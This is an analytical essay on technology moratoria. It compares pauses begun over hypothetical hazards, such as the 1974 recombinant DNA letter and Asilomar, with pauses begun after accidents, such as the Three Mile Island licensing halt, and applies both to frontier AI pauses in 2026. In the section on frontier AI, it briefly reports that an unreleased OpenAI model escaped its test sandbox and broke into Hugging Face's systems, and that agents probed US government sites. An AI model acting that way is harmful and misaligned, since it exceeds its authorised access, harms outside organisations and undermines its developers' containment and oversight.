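# Technology moratoria begun on hypothetical hazards and those begun after accidents

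## What a moratorium is and the two ways one begins

A technology moratorium is a temporary halt to a defined activity, such as a class of experiments, the licensing of reactors or the training of AI models. It lasts until a stated date or until a stated condition is met. Either the people who carry out the activity adopt it themselves, or an authority imposes it on them.

In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer et al., 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. The experiments had harmed nobody, and the eleven signers wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

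On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misjudged what was happening, and about half the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors, then stopped granting operating licences to plants awaiting them, according to its own short history.

One halt began because people feared a hazard, and the other began after a reactor was wrecked. This difference may affect whether people comply with a halt, and how long the halt and its consequences last. It also matters for the most advanced AI systems, where both kinds of pause appeared in 2026. Comparing the two kinds requires precise definitions because people use the word "moratorium" for very different things.

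### Moratorium, ban, delay and de facto halt

The word "moratorium" comes from Roman law, where it meant an imperial edict that let a debtor put off payment. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compares twelve modern cases and sorts them by purpose into three types. It defines a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity, midway between allowing it and banning it outright. A permanent ban may follow, or the activity may resume, either as before or under new controls.

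Anyone setting up a moratorium has to decide which activities it stops, who adopts it, whom it binds, and what ends it. It can end on a set date, after an outside event, by a vote, or through some mixture of these. The enforcement available depends on who adopts the moratorium and whom it binds. Herzog and Parson point out that a group binding itself often has only persuasion, while an outside authority may also control money or the law.

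A moratorium differs from a ban in having a condition that ends it, but that condition can be hard to meet. Several US states forbid new nuclear plants until a permanent federal repository for nuclear waste exists, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). The country still has no such repository, and no state can build the federal one itself, so these moratoria work much like bans. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper written for a US bioethics commission in 1997, Cook-Deegan calls a moratorium that is meant to work this way "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

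A moratorium can also become a ban without anyone deciding to impose one. Cook-Deegan recounts that in 1985 Congress suspended certain research on human fetuses while it waited for a new congressional bioethics committee to comment. The committee lost its funding in 1989 without having issued a report. The suspension lasted until 1993, and Cook-Deegan counts those last years as a ban because nobody remained who could meet the condition for ending it.

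Delay is a broader idea than a moratorium, because a technology can arrive late without anyone suspending it. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas gives the example of mechanised sawmills, which inventors in England avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas uses "restraint" only for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, which is not a moratorium either because it has no termination condition. Many of the cases he collects are simply abandoned projects, such as the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton bomb.

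A de facto moratorium is a halt that no authority has formally declared. The best-documented one concerns genetically modified crops in Europe. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization that the European Communities had stopped approving biotech products. The Europeans denied that any moratorium existed. According to the US Trade Representative's record of the dispute, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the WTO panel found that there had been one between June 1999 and August 2003, and that it had caused undue delay for 24 of the 27 products at issue. Five member states, the European Commission, or both had blocked approvals through action or inaction, according to the summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties.

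Undeclared halts are hard to date. In their complaints, the United States and Canada put the start in October 1998, eight months earlier than the WTO panel did, and August 2003 is only the month when the WTO set up the panel.

### What sets a moratorium off

An anticipatory moratorium begins because people fear a harm that has not occurred. An incident-triggered moratorium begins in response to an accident, a lapse or a near miss. A rough test is whether anyone can name when and where something went wrong. By this test, the 1974 letter began an anticipatory moratorium, and the 1979 licensing halt was incident-triggered.

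Three sorts of case strain the test.

Some moratoria begin after researchers demonstrate a new capability. Akst recalls in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that research on dangerous viruses made headlines in 2012, after two groups gave the bird flu virus H5N1 the ability to pass between mammals. A pause that follows such a result is a capability-triggered pause. It belongs with the anticipatory kind because the experiment succeeded and the harm remained hypothetical. Its backers can, however, point to a concrete result, which the signers of 1974 largely lacked.

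Near misses count as incidents because a physical failure took place, regardless of how much harm followed. The owners of Three Mile Island lost a reactor, but fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 inside it escaped, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable health effects on workers or the public. Licensing stopped even though the accident was close to a near miss for public health.

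Someone also has to notice a near miss before it can lead to a pause. The Commission recognised only afterwards that similar malfunctions had happened at other plants, and that nobody had collected the reports or passed them on. None of those earlier malfunctions led to a pause.

The hardest case to classify is an accident in one activity that prompts a pause on another. In *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of biomedical research, cited a series of biosafety incidents at government laboratories. The pause covered only new funding for gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It counts as incident-triggered because real lapses prompted it. But those lapses showed only that mistakes happen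 in laboratories. Justifying the pause also requires an argument about what the same mistakes would do with a worse virus, and a researcher whose own laboratory had a clean record could reasonably dispute that argument.

A moratorium can also have both kinds of trigger. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused part of its training work after two developments. In July its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Other tests had indicated that a forthcoming model might have "critical" hacking abilities. The pause was therefore partly incident-triggered and partly capability-triggered, and crediting it to one cause would require evidence that this cause would have been enough by itself.

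### Measuring compliance and durability

Compliance is the share of those covered by a pause who stop the suspended activity. Both the number who stop and the number covered can be misleading.

The denominator is the number of people or projects that the pause covers. In 2014 this was small. According to *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), a set of answers from the US Department of Health and Human Services, NIH at first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. Work under contract stopped, while the pause was only voluntary for work under existing grants. The Congressional Research Service judged the pause's overall extent and impact unclear, and noted for scale that a single NIH institute had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 fiscal year.

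Everyone covered by a narrow pause can comply with it while the activity continues elsewhere. Federal limits on funding for in vitro fertilisation research are an example. By Cook-Deegan's account, researchers with federal money appear to have respected the limits, with one possible exception, but private centres carried on the same kind of research, using clinical fees and donations. The policy therefore did very little to stop the research, and Cook-Deegan adds that lawmakers knew this when they chose it.

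The top of the fraction is the number who stopped, and the usual evidence for it is that nobody has reported a breach. Cook-Deegan writes that no violations of the voluntary DNA pause are known. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* goes further and calls the pause "universally observed". Cook-Deegan's wording is safer, because a breach could have gone unreported. In early 1977, a San Francisco laboratory broke the rules that had replaced the pause, and the public learned of it only that September, from a reporter at *Science*.

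When a regulator stops issuing operating licences for reactors, utilities comply almost automatically because they cannot lawfully start up a reactor without one. Their compliance is therefore little evidence of whether they agreed with the halt. A voluntary pause is a much better test of whether insiders, the people or organisations that carry out the activity, accept the reason for stopping.

A moratorium's durability needs to be measured both by how long the suspension lasts and by how long the rules it leaves behind stay in force. Even the length of the suspension depends on which activity is counted. After Three Mile Island, the licensing pause lasted about eleven months for fuel loading and low-power testing, ending in February 1980, and about seventeen months for full-power operation, ending that August. The planned length is also an unreliable guide to the actual one. HHS said in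 2014 that its review should take 12 months, but the funding pause was to end only when a new federal policy was adopted.

Every case in the following sections therefore faces the same three-part check:

- Whom did the pause cover, and who remained free to carry on?
- Which of those covered stopped, and how does anyone know?
- How long did the suspension last, and how long did the resulting rules last?

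### Why a short pause can leave lasting rules

A moratorium and the oversight that follows it often last for very different lengths of time. Federal rules replaced the voluntary pause on recombinant DNA work within about seven months. Cook-Deegan writes that a new NIH advisory committee met on the day the scientists' conference at Asilomar, California, ended in February 1975, and adopted the conference's draft statement as its interim rules. The committee was still at work two decades later, and by December 1996 it had considered 149 proposals for gene therapy, a very different kind of work from the bacterial experiments of 1974.

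Part of the explanation is that many pauses end when somebody finishes an evaluation or writes a policy, so people restart the activity by producing rules. The reactor halt had this form. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied to a letter of 4 May 1979 that asked for a moratorium, and wrote that it would issue no new reactor licences until it had evaluated the accident (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2021, correspondence since released).

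Insiders also have good reason to accept rules as a condition of restarting work, because they lose time, money or priority over rivals while the pause lasts. The rules are then easier to maintain than the pause was, because someone has to keep defending a pause against everyone who wants to get back to work, while a rule with a staff and a place in the regulations stays until someone takes the trouble to remove it.

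Rules can also have wider effects than the pause. The 1979 halt affected only plants waiting for a licence. The emergency-planning rule prompted by the accident applied to operating plants too, and required each utility to have an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles. In the late 1980s state governments were still using that rule to fight the opening of two finished plants, Shoreham on Long Island and Seabrook in New Hampshire.

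A moratorium does not always lead to rules. During the fetal research suspension of 1985, the committee that Congress was waiting for produced none, and the suspension continued. Cook-Deegan doubts that scientists would have respected the DNA guidelines so well had they been more burdensome, less flexible or scientifically suspect. Lasting rules must be acceptable to insiders for years, which is harder to achieve than a pause of a few months.

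### Frontier AI and what a pause could stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A handful of companies lead it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Chinese developers behind them. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the research group's capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. A pause of a few months therefore holds back more progress now than it would have a few years ago.

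A developer could pause at any of three stages, which are training, internal testing and release. During training, the company first trains a model on enormous amounts of text and other data. It then usually uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scores well. During internal testing, which in practice overlaps with training, staff measure what the model can do, including whether it can do anything dangerous. At release, customers get access to the model.

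A moratorium can stop one stage of work while others continue. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models closest to deployment and held its largest planned training run for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations went on. Reuters' headline was *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026), and ABC News' was *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Both descriptions are fair, but only the suspension of specific runs fits the definition of a moratorium, because a general slowdown has no defined activity whose suspension anyone could check.

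The stage at which a pause applies also determines which harms it can prevent. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased and had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during tests. A moratorium on release alone would not have prevented the attack.

Some AI developers have written down in advance when they would pause or delay work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes published safety frameworks in which companies name capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training build biological or chemical weapons. The frameworks connect test results to decisions about development or release. A company that promises to stop or delay if a model reaches such a capability without adequate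 safeguards has made a conditional commitment, and a pause under that promise would be capability-triggered.

In September 2026 OpenAI halted training again after its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. The company told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause applied only to OpenAI, so its competitors could continue, and OpenAI itself would decide when it had met its condition.

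## Theory: how the trigger could affect compliance and duration

The event that triggers a pause can affect whether rivals join it and how long it lasts, because it changes how much attention the danger gets and how likely people think it is. Relevant theories from political science, probability and economics do not all favour the same kind of pause.

### Public attention after an accident

In a 1984 book, the political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known account of how issues reach governments. It describes three streams of activity, defined here as in Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something policymakers should deal with. In the policy stream, analysts and experts develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in the public mood. Occasionally the streams meet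 and open what Kingdon called a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as an often fleeting opportunity.

Kingdon, as quoted in *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, says that people who miss a window of opportunity have to wait for another. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that most windows close unused because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist already.

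An order to stop takes much less drafting than a rulebook, so a government can adopt a moratorium while the issue still has attention and write the rules later. The moratorium may even prolong that attention, because people who have had to stop work keep asking when they can start again.

Kingdon also introduced the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible, harmful event that moves an issue up the political agenda. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He found that such events change what Congress discusses, but by very different amounts, depending largely on whether organised groups are ready to use them. Earthquakes had a community of scientists and engineers who pressed for prevention, while hurricanes had no comparable lobby and the debate after them was more about relief. An accident is therefore not enough to produce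 a moratorium if no group is pressing for one.

People may still disagree about policy after an accident. In a later conference paper, Birkland notes that people use events to argue both for and against policy change. After a reactor accident, for example, opponents of nuclear power can point to the melted core, while supporters can point to the containment building that kept most of the radioactivity in.

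Attention also fades. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. A problem exists and alarms some experts, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event or some other cause alarms the public, which is confident that someone can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
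4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored.
5. The issue drifts out of view, with occasional revivals.

An incident-triggered moratorium usually begins in the second stage, and its drawbacks become obvious in the third. Public support for it should therefore be broad at first and then shrink, even if the danger has not changed. An anticipatory moratorium typically begins in the first stage, when there is little public alarm, so its survival depends much more on whether insiders remain convinced that it is needed.

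Downs wrote that the institutions and programmes people create at the height of concern "almost always persist" after it fades. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his account using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. The busiest periods came during the peak of public concern or immediately after it.

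This supports the idea that a short period of alarm can leave permanent institutions behind, though the test is rough. Two of the five areas, defence and international affairs, peaked in the 1940s, so their "before" period was only seven years long and their "after" period included the Cold War. Peters and Hogwood also did not separate surges that followed accidents from those that followed warnings, so their figures cannot show which trigger leaves more institutions behind.

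### Early pauses and vested interests

Theories of attention leave out that a technology keeps growing while people wait for an accident. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that in a technology's early years nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the other half of his dilemma: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

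Collingridge called the later condition entrenchment. He measured the difficulty of control partly by the cost of correcting a decision that proves mistaken. This cost is high for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and specialised infrastructure, and nuclear power was one of his main cases. According to Genus and Stirling's account of his work, competition worsens entrenchment because rival firms or countries concentrate on developing the same approach and stop considering others.

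An anticipatory moratorium should therefore face fewer vested interests but rest on weaker evidence. A biologist who postpones an experiment loses some months and perhaps the credit for being first, while a utility with a finished reactor and no licence has to pay interest on an idle plant.

The dilemma does not always hold. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson considers knowledge of a risk separately from the capacity to control it, and finds that as a technology ages, a gain in one does not always come with a loss in the other. A new technology can cause harm in a familiar way, for example by emitting a known pollutant, so good evidence can exist early. Nuclear power was well established by the time of its major accidents, but its dangers are concentrated in a small number of plants run by technically competent organisations, which makes them easier to supervise.

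Parson finds that knowledge of the risks was very weak in recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, but control over the work was unusually strong. Experts disagreed about whether the catastrophic risks were real. But public agencies paid for much of the work, and their decisions also influenced privately funded researchers. The researchers belonged to small, closely connected networks where they could debate the risks. On this account, an early pause works because public agencies fund much of the activity and few people do it, so a young technology with many private backers would not have the same advantage. Parson also admits that luck may explain why recombinant DNA research caused no catastrophe.

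He places AI in a different group, with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, where one name covers many different activities. A rule for such a field can easily cover too much or too little, and people can sometimes get around it with small technical changes. If he is right, a moratorium on "advanced AI" would have a compliance problem even if every developer meant to obey, because they could disagree about what it covered.

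### How much an accident should change beliefs

A worked example shows how much stronger the evidence can be after an accident. Suppose one estimate is that a reactor has a serious accident once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and another is once in 1,000. An observer thinks the two estimates equally likely and then watches 500 reactor-years of operation.

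The expected number of accidents in that time is 500/20,000 = 0.025 at the lower rate and 500/1,000 = 0.5 at the higher one. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the Poisson formula gives a probability of e^(−m) for no accidents and m × e^(−m) for exactly one, where *m* is the expected number. We can then use Bayes' rule to compare how well each rate accounts for what happened.

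| In 500 reactor-years | Probability at 1 in 20,000 | Probability at 1 in 1,000 | Resulting probability of the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 0.975 | 0.607 | 0.607 / (0.975 + 0.607) = 38% |
| One accident | 0.024 | 0.303 | 0.303 / (0.024 + 0.303) = 93% |

Without an accident, the observer's probability falls only from 50% to 38%. One accident raises the same observer's probability to 93%. Returning to even odds would then take about 2,650 more reactor-years without an accident, or more than 26 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. The reasons for caution can therefore outlast public interest by decades.

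The higher rate is hypothetical, but the lower one comes from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400). According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, the Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The study used fault trees, which trace how failures of individual parts could combine into a meltdown. According to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the calculations were uncertain because data were scarce, but the executive summary presented the low probabilities with unwarranted confidence. In 1977, after strong criticism, the Commission appointed outside reviewers, the Lewis Committee, who called the study's error bounds "greatly understated".

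Not everyone thought experience had refuted the estimate. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) compared the estimate with the records of US commercial reactors, reactors worldwide, and reactors worldwide plus the US Navy's, and concluded that the study's core-melt probability could not be too low. The choice of record affects the result. If the one accident had come in 2,000 reactor-years instead of 500, the probability of the higher rate in the example would be 75%, not 93%.

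The example also leaves out several things that matter for a pause:

- **Starting beliefs.** An engineer who gave the higher rate only a 1% chance beforehand would give it about 11% after the accident. Insiders and the public can see the same event, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to stop.
- **Severity.** A rate of core melts is not a rate of deaths. Three Mile Island was evidence both that cores could melt and that containment could work.
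- **Change.** Designs differ, and operators make repairs after an accident, so the rate does not stay constant.
- **Other possible rates.** The truth could lie between the two estimates or outside them.

When nobody has had a chance to observe a hazard, the observer has no record to update on, so the estimate stays at 50% or rests on arguments alone. A capability test adds some evidence, mostly about what could happen if something went wrong and much less about how often things go wrong. Insiders who doubt the danger therefore have more room to refuse a moratorium begun before any accident than one begun after.

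### A cause that someone can fix

An accident also gives investigators something specific to examine. Findings such as the stuck valve and the operators' errors at Three Mile Island are a good reason to stop similar plants until their owners have checked the valves and retrained the staff, and an equally good reason to restart the plants afterwards.

People can restart work paused over a hypothetical hazard only after agreeing on what would count as safe enough, because there is no broken part to replace. A small group of experts might agree on precautions at a single meeting. But if nobody has the authority or knowledge to decide what is safe enough, the pause may continue by default, as the suspension of fetal research did after its committee lost its funding.

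Fixing the known cause of an accident can leave most of the danger. Suppose the higher accident rate of 1 in 1,000 is correct, and stuck valves cause a fifth of accidents. Perfect valves would lower the rate only to 1 in 1,250. But pressure to restart may grow faster than safety improves, because people can see the repair but not the remaining causes.

A specific cause can also narrow the pause, because competitors can say that the fault was in someone else's equipment, training or management and that they have no reason to stop.

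### Keeping to a pause when others might not

Even people who believe a technology is dangerous may break a voluntary pause if they expect others to. They face a collective-action problem in which everyone may prefer that all stop, but each does better by continuing while the rest stop, and nobody wants to be the only one who stopped.

The number of parties matters a great deal. If each party independently keeps to a pause with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them do is:

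- 0.95^5, or about 77%, among 5 parties
- 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, among 100 parties

For 100 parties to match the 77%, each would need a 99.7% chance of keeping to the pause. Average compliance is 95% in both groups, but the larger group is far more likely to contain at least one party that carries on. If harm grows in proportion to the activity, 95% compliance removes most of it, but if a single laboratory or company could cause a catastrophe, the important figure is the chance that every party complies.

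It is unrealistic to assume that the parties decide independently, because they watch each other and often depend on the same institutions. If one funder decides for all 100 laboratories and upholds the pause with probability 0.95, the chance that they all comply is also 95%, however many there are. The close networks and public funding that Parson describes have some of this effect.

Dependence can also destroy a pause. Suppose one defection makes everyone else give up. Among 5 parties, the pause then holds completely 77% of the time and otherwise collapses completely, so average compliance falls from 95% to 77%. Among 100 parties, it falls to 0.6%. Real groups lie between these extremes, and it helps a great deal if members can see who has stopped.

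An accident can make a joint pause easier because everyone learns of it at about the same time and knows that the others have too. When a hazard is only forecast, each party estimates the danger for itself. In a large group, the most optimistic estimate may be badly wrong, and whoever holds it has the least reason to stop. But an accident at one company can also split the group if its rivals see it as that company's problem and an opportunity for themselves.

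### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

These mechanisms concern whether people will pause. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines when society should want them to. In its model, people learn about a technology by doing, because using it on a larger scale reveals its effects, and by waiting, because research and experience accumulate over time even if the scale stays the same.

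The technology in the model is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. A firm chooses how far to scale it up in each period. If the technology is good, a larger scale brings more benefit, and if it is bad, more harm. Two further assumptions drive the result:

- **Scaling up is irreversible.** The firm can stop growing, but it cannot go back to a smaller scale.
- **The firm is too willing to take risks.** If society's payoff is v, the firm's payoff is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function with g(0) = 0. This can mean that other people bear part of the harm, or that the firm captures an outsized share of the gains when things go well.

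The firm also knows at least as much as the regulator, who does not know exactly what the firm has learned or how much its interests differ from society's.

A simple example with invented numbers illustrates these assumptions. There are two periods, and the technology has an 80% chance of being good. At full scale, it brings society +1 per period if it is good and −3 if it is bad. Scaling up at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 per period, or 0.4 in total. If waiting one period would reveal whether the technology is good, society could scale up in the second period only if it is, for an expected value of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Waiting is therefore worth twice as much, even though scaling up at once also has a positive expected value.

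If the firm bears only a third of the harm, a harmful outcome is worth −1 to the firm and −3 to society. Scaling up at once is then worth 0.6 per period to the firm, or 1.2 in total, compared with 0.8 for waiting, so the firm will not pause unless someone makes it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go faster. Below the limit, the firm can choose its own pace without penalty. The regulator updates the limit as information arrives. They prove that this policy gives society the best worst-case outcome across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows it. This works because the firm is keener to scale up than society is, so if it chooses to go slower than the limit, society also gains from the delay.

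The second theorem shows that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator would never have reason to replace it later. A moratorium with a fixed end date, by contrast, expires on schedule even if the news in the meantime has been bad.

A moratorium amounts to a speed limit that holds the technology at its current scale. In this model, it can be the right policy before any harm has occurred if waiting is likely to teach people something. If waiting teaches nothing, the delay is pure loss. In the two-period case, society would get 0.2 for waiting instead of 0.4. Where people can learn only by doing, a complete halt also stops the learning, so slow growth is better than none. Waiting can also help if it gives people time to develop safeguards that turn a bad technology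 into a good one, and the model can include this benefit.

The model is of little use for studying compliance because it has one firm with no competitors and an infinite penalty for breaking the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

They comment on a real proposal, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. They write that with hindsight it "seems premature", because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hindsight is also a poor test of an anticipatory pause. In the two-period case, waiting is the better decision even though the technology turns out to be good four times out of five.

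### Predictions that the cases can test

The theories conflict most over compliance. By Collingridge's argument, early pauses should be easier to obey because people have less to lose. By the Bayesian argument, pauses after accidents should be easier to obey because sceptics have more reason to believe in the danger. Only actual cases can show which effect is larger. The theories lead to five predictions, each of which could fail:

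| Subject | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary compliance | Anticipatory moratoria hold when the insiders are few, know each other and share a funder. | A large, competitive field keeps to one, or a small, close-knit field breaks one. |
| Breadth of support | After an accident, people who had opposed restrictions accept a pause. | Only the organisation that had the accident stops. |
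| Length of the suspension | Incident-triggered moratoria end soon after someone fixes the identified cause. Anticipatory ones vary much more. | Pauses after accidents continue for years after the repairs. |
| Lasting rules | Rules written while attention is high outlive both the pause and the alarm, whichever trigger came first. | Governments repeal the rules once the public loses interest. |
| Vested interests | The more money an industry has already committed, the narrower its moratorium. | A mature industry accepts a broad halt. |

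## Case history: the recombinant DNA pause of 1974

The recombinant DNA researchers of 1974 were a small, publicly funded network, the kind in which a voluntary anticipatory moratorium should hold. The evidence that it did hold is fairly good for scientists in that network and poor for everyone else, although several accounts report that it held everywhere.

### Putting foreign genes into a gut bacterium

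To make recombinant DNA, biologists take DNA from two organisms, cut it at specific points with proteins called restriction enzymes, and join the pieces. In gene cloning, they then put the hybrid into a bacterium, often on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to each other. The bacterium copies the foreign gene each time it divides, so researchers soon have as many copies as they want.

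The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human intestine. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, now called the Berg letter after its first signer, pointed out that *E. coli* can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or one from a tumour virus, might therefore leave the laboratory in a researcher's intestine and spread. No one had seen this happen or knew enough to rule it out.

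Laboratory habits made the worry more reasonable. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health when it issued its rules for this research, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that scientists handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs.

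SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, raised the most concern. Around the beginning of 1973, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg arranged blood tests for his laboratory staff, who worked with the virus. All of them had antibodies to SV40, according to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, so the virus had entered their bodies. This was close to a near miss, but the pause still counts as anticipatory because the staff had been exposed to the natural virus rather than a recombinant one, none of them fell ill, and the Berg letter does not mention the tests.

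### From one postponed experiment to a public appeal

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Berg's, told a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that she planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was indignant, but he asked other scientists for their opinions and that autumn postponed the *E. coli* experiment. In 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to join DNA from different sources. She used it to make SV40 hybrids, then sterilised them instead of testing whether bacteria would copy them.

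Berg's laboratory was the first to stop, and it lost ground to nearby researchers who had made no such commitment, which is a risk for anyone who pauses alone. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), were the first to clone genes, using bacterial plasmids. They then cloned frog DNA with another of Berg's students, John Morrow, who did not tell Berg until the experiment was finished. Yi argues that the halt on tumour-virus work gave Cohen and Boyer their opportunity.

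Boyer described the new method in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal scientific meetings. Participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and the conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published their letter in *Science* that September. The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. Meanwhile, other scientists were asking for plasmids, and some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Time's *Doomsday* quotes him as saying he was "really shocked".

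The committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974 and drafted the letter, which asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria a toxin or a resistance to antibiotics that their strain lacked, or that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

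It set looser limits on a third group of experiments. Researchers were to weigh carefully any plan to join animal DNA to plasmid or bacterial virus DNA, but they could go ahead. This group included the frog experiment and the idea of making human insulin in bacteria, so the most commercially promising research was never formally suspended.

The deferral would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Either could have taken years, but the letter also called for an international meeting in early 1975, so scientists had a rough date in mind.

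### Asilomar and the end of the pause

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 90 were American and the rest came from twelve other countries. The biologist David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened by ruling out discussion of biological weapons and of genetic engineering in humans. These limits made agreement easier but excluded much of what worried the critics. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter asking that the moratorium continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

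The scientists disagreed about how to rank the dangers. James Watson, who had co-discovered DNA's structure and signed the Berg letter, called for ending the moratorium without detailed restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening, lawyers explained how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have final authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

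The organisers worked through the night on a statement that matched safety precautions to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment. It combined physical containment, such as sealed laboratories, with biological containment, which used bacteria and viruses too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. Four or five people voted against it on the last morning, among them Watson, Cohen and the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg. Participants also agreed that some experiments should not go ahead for the time being.

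NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and the general pause ended. Fredrickson dates the adoption to 28 February, Cook-Deegan to 27 February.

### How anyone could know that everyone complied

*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), by two of the conference's organisers, makes the same claim of universal compliance as the National Library of Medicine. So does *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. None of the three explains how anyone checked. They are probably not independent sources either, since most accounts of the episode draw on the memories of the same small group.

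The organisers had some ways of hearing about a breach, although no inspectors visited laboratories. Anyone planning a deferred experiment needed materials, and signers of the letter supplied many of them. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the most useful cutting enzyme, and Cohen had isolated a key plasmid. Scientists who telephoned Berg for materials often described what they meant to do, according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an article in the Science History Institute's magazine, *Distillations*. Competition for credit also helped, because biologists had to publish a discovery to get credit for it, and a paper reporting a deferred experiment would have exposed its author.

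These checks would have missed a failed experiment, a secret one, or one published later with vague dates. If a breach had an even chance of being reported, the absence of any report only halves the odds that one occurred.

Direct evidence shows that some scientists stopped. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama was making new plasmids when the letter appeared. He sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to stop that work and not to begin any of the second type. Baltimore set aside his polio studies. Both men strongly supported the pause, so we can infer little from their example about what reluctant scientists did.

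The same community had complied less well with an earlier set of precautions. From 1972, NIH shared certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions, but Fredrickson mentions in a footnote that a number of them did not follow it. That agreement bound named individuals, whereas the 1974 appeal was a letter in a journal.

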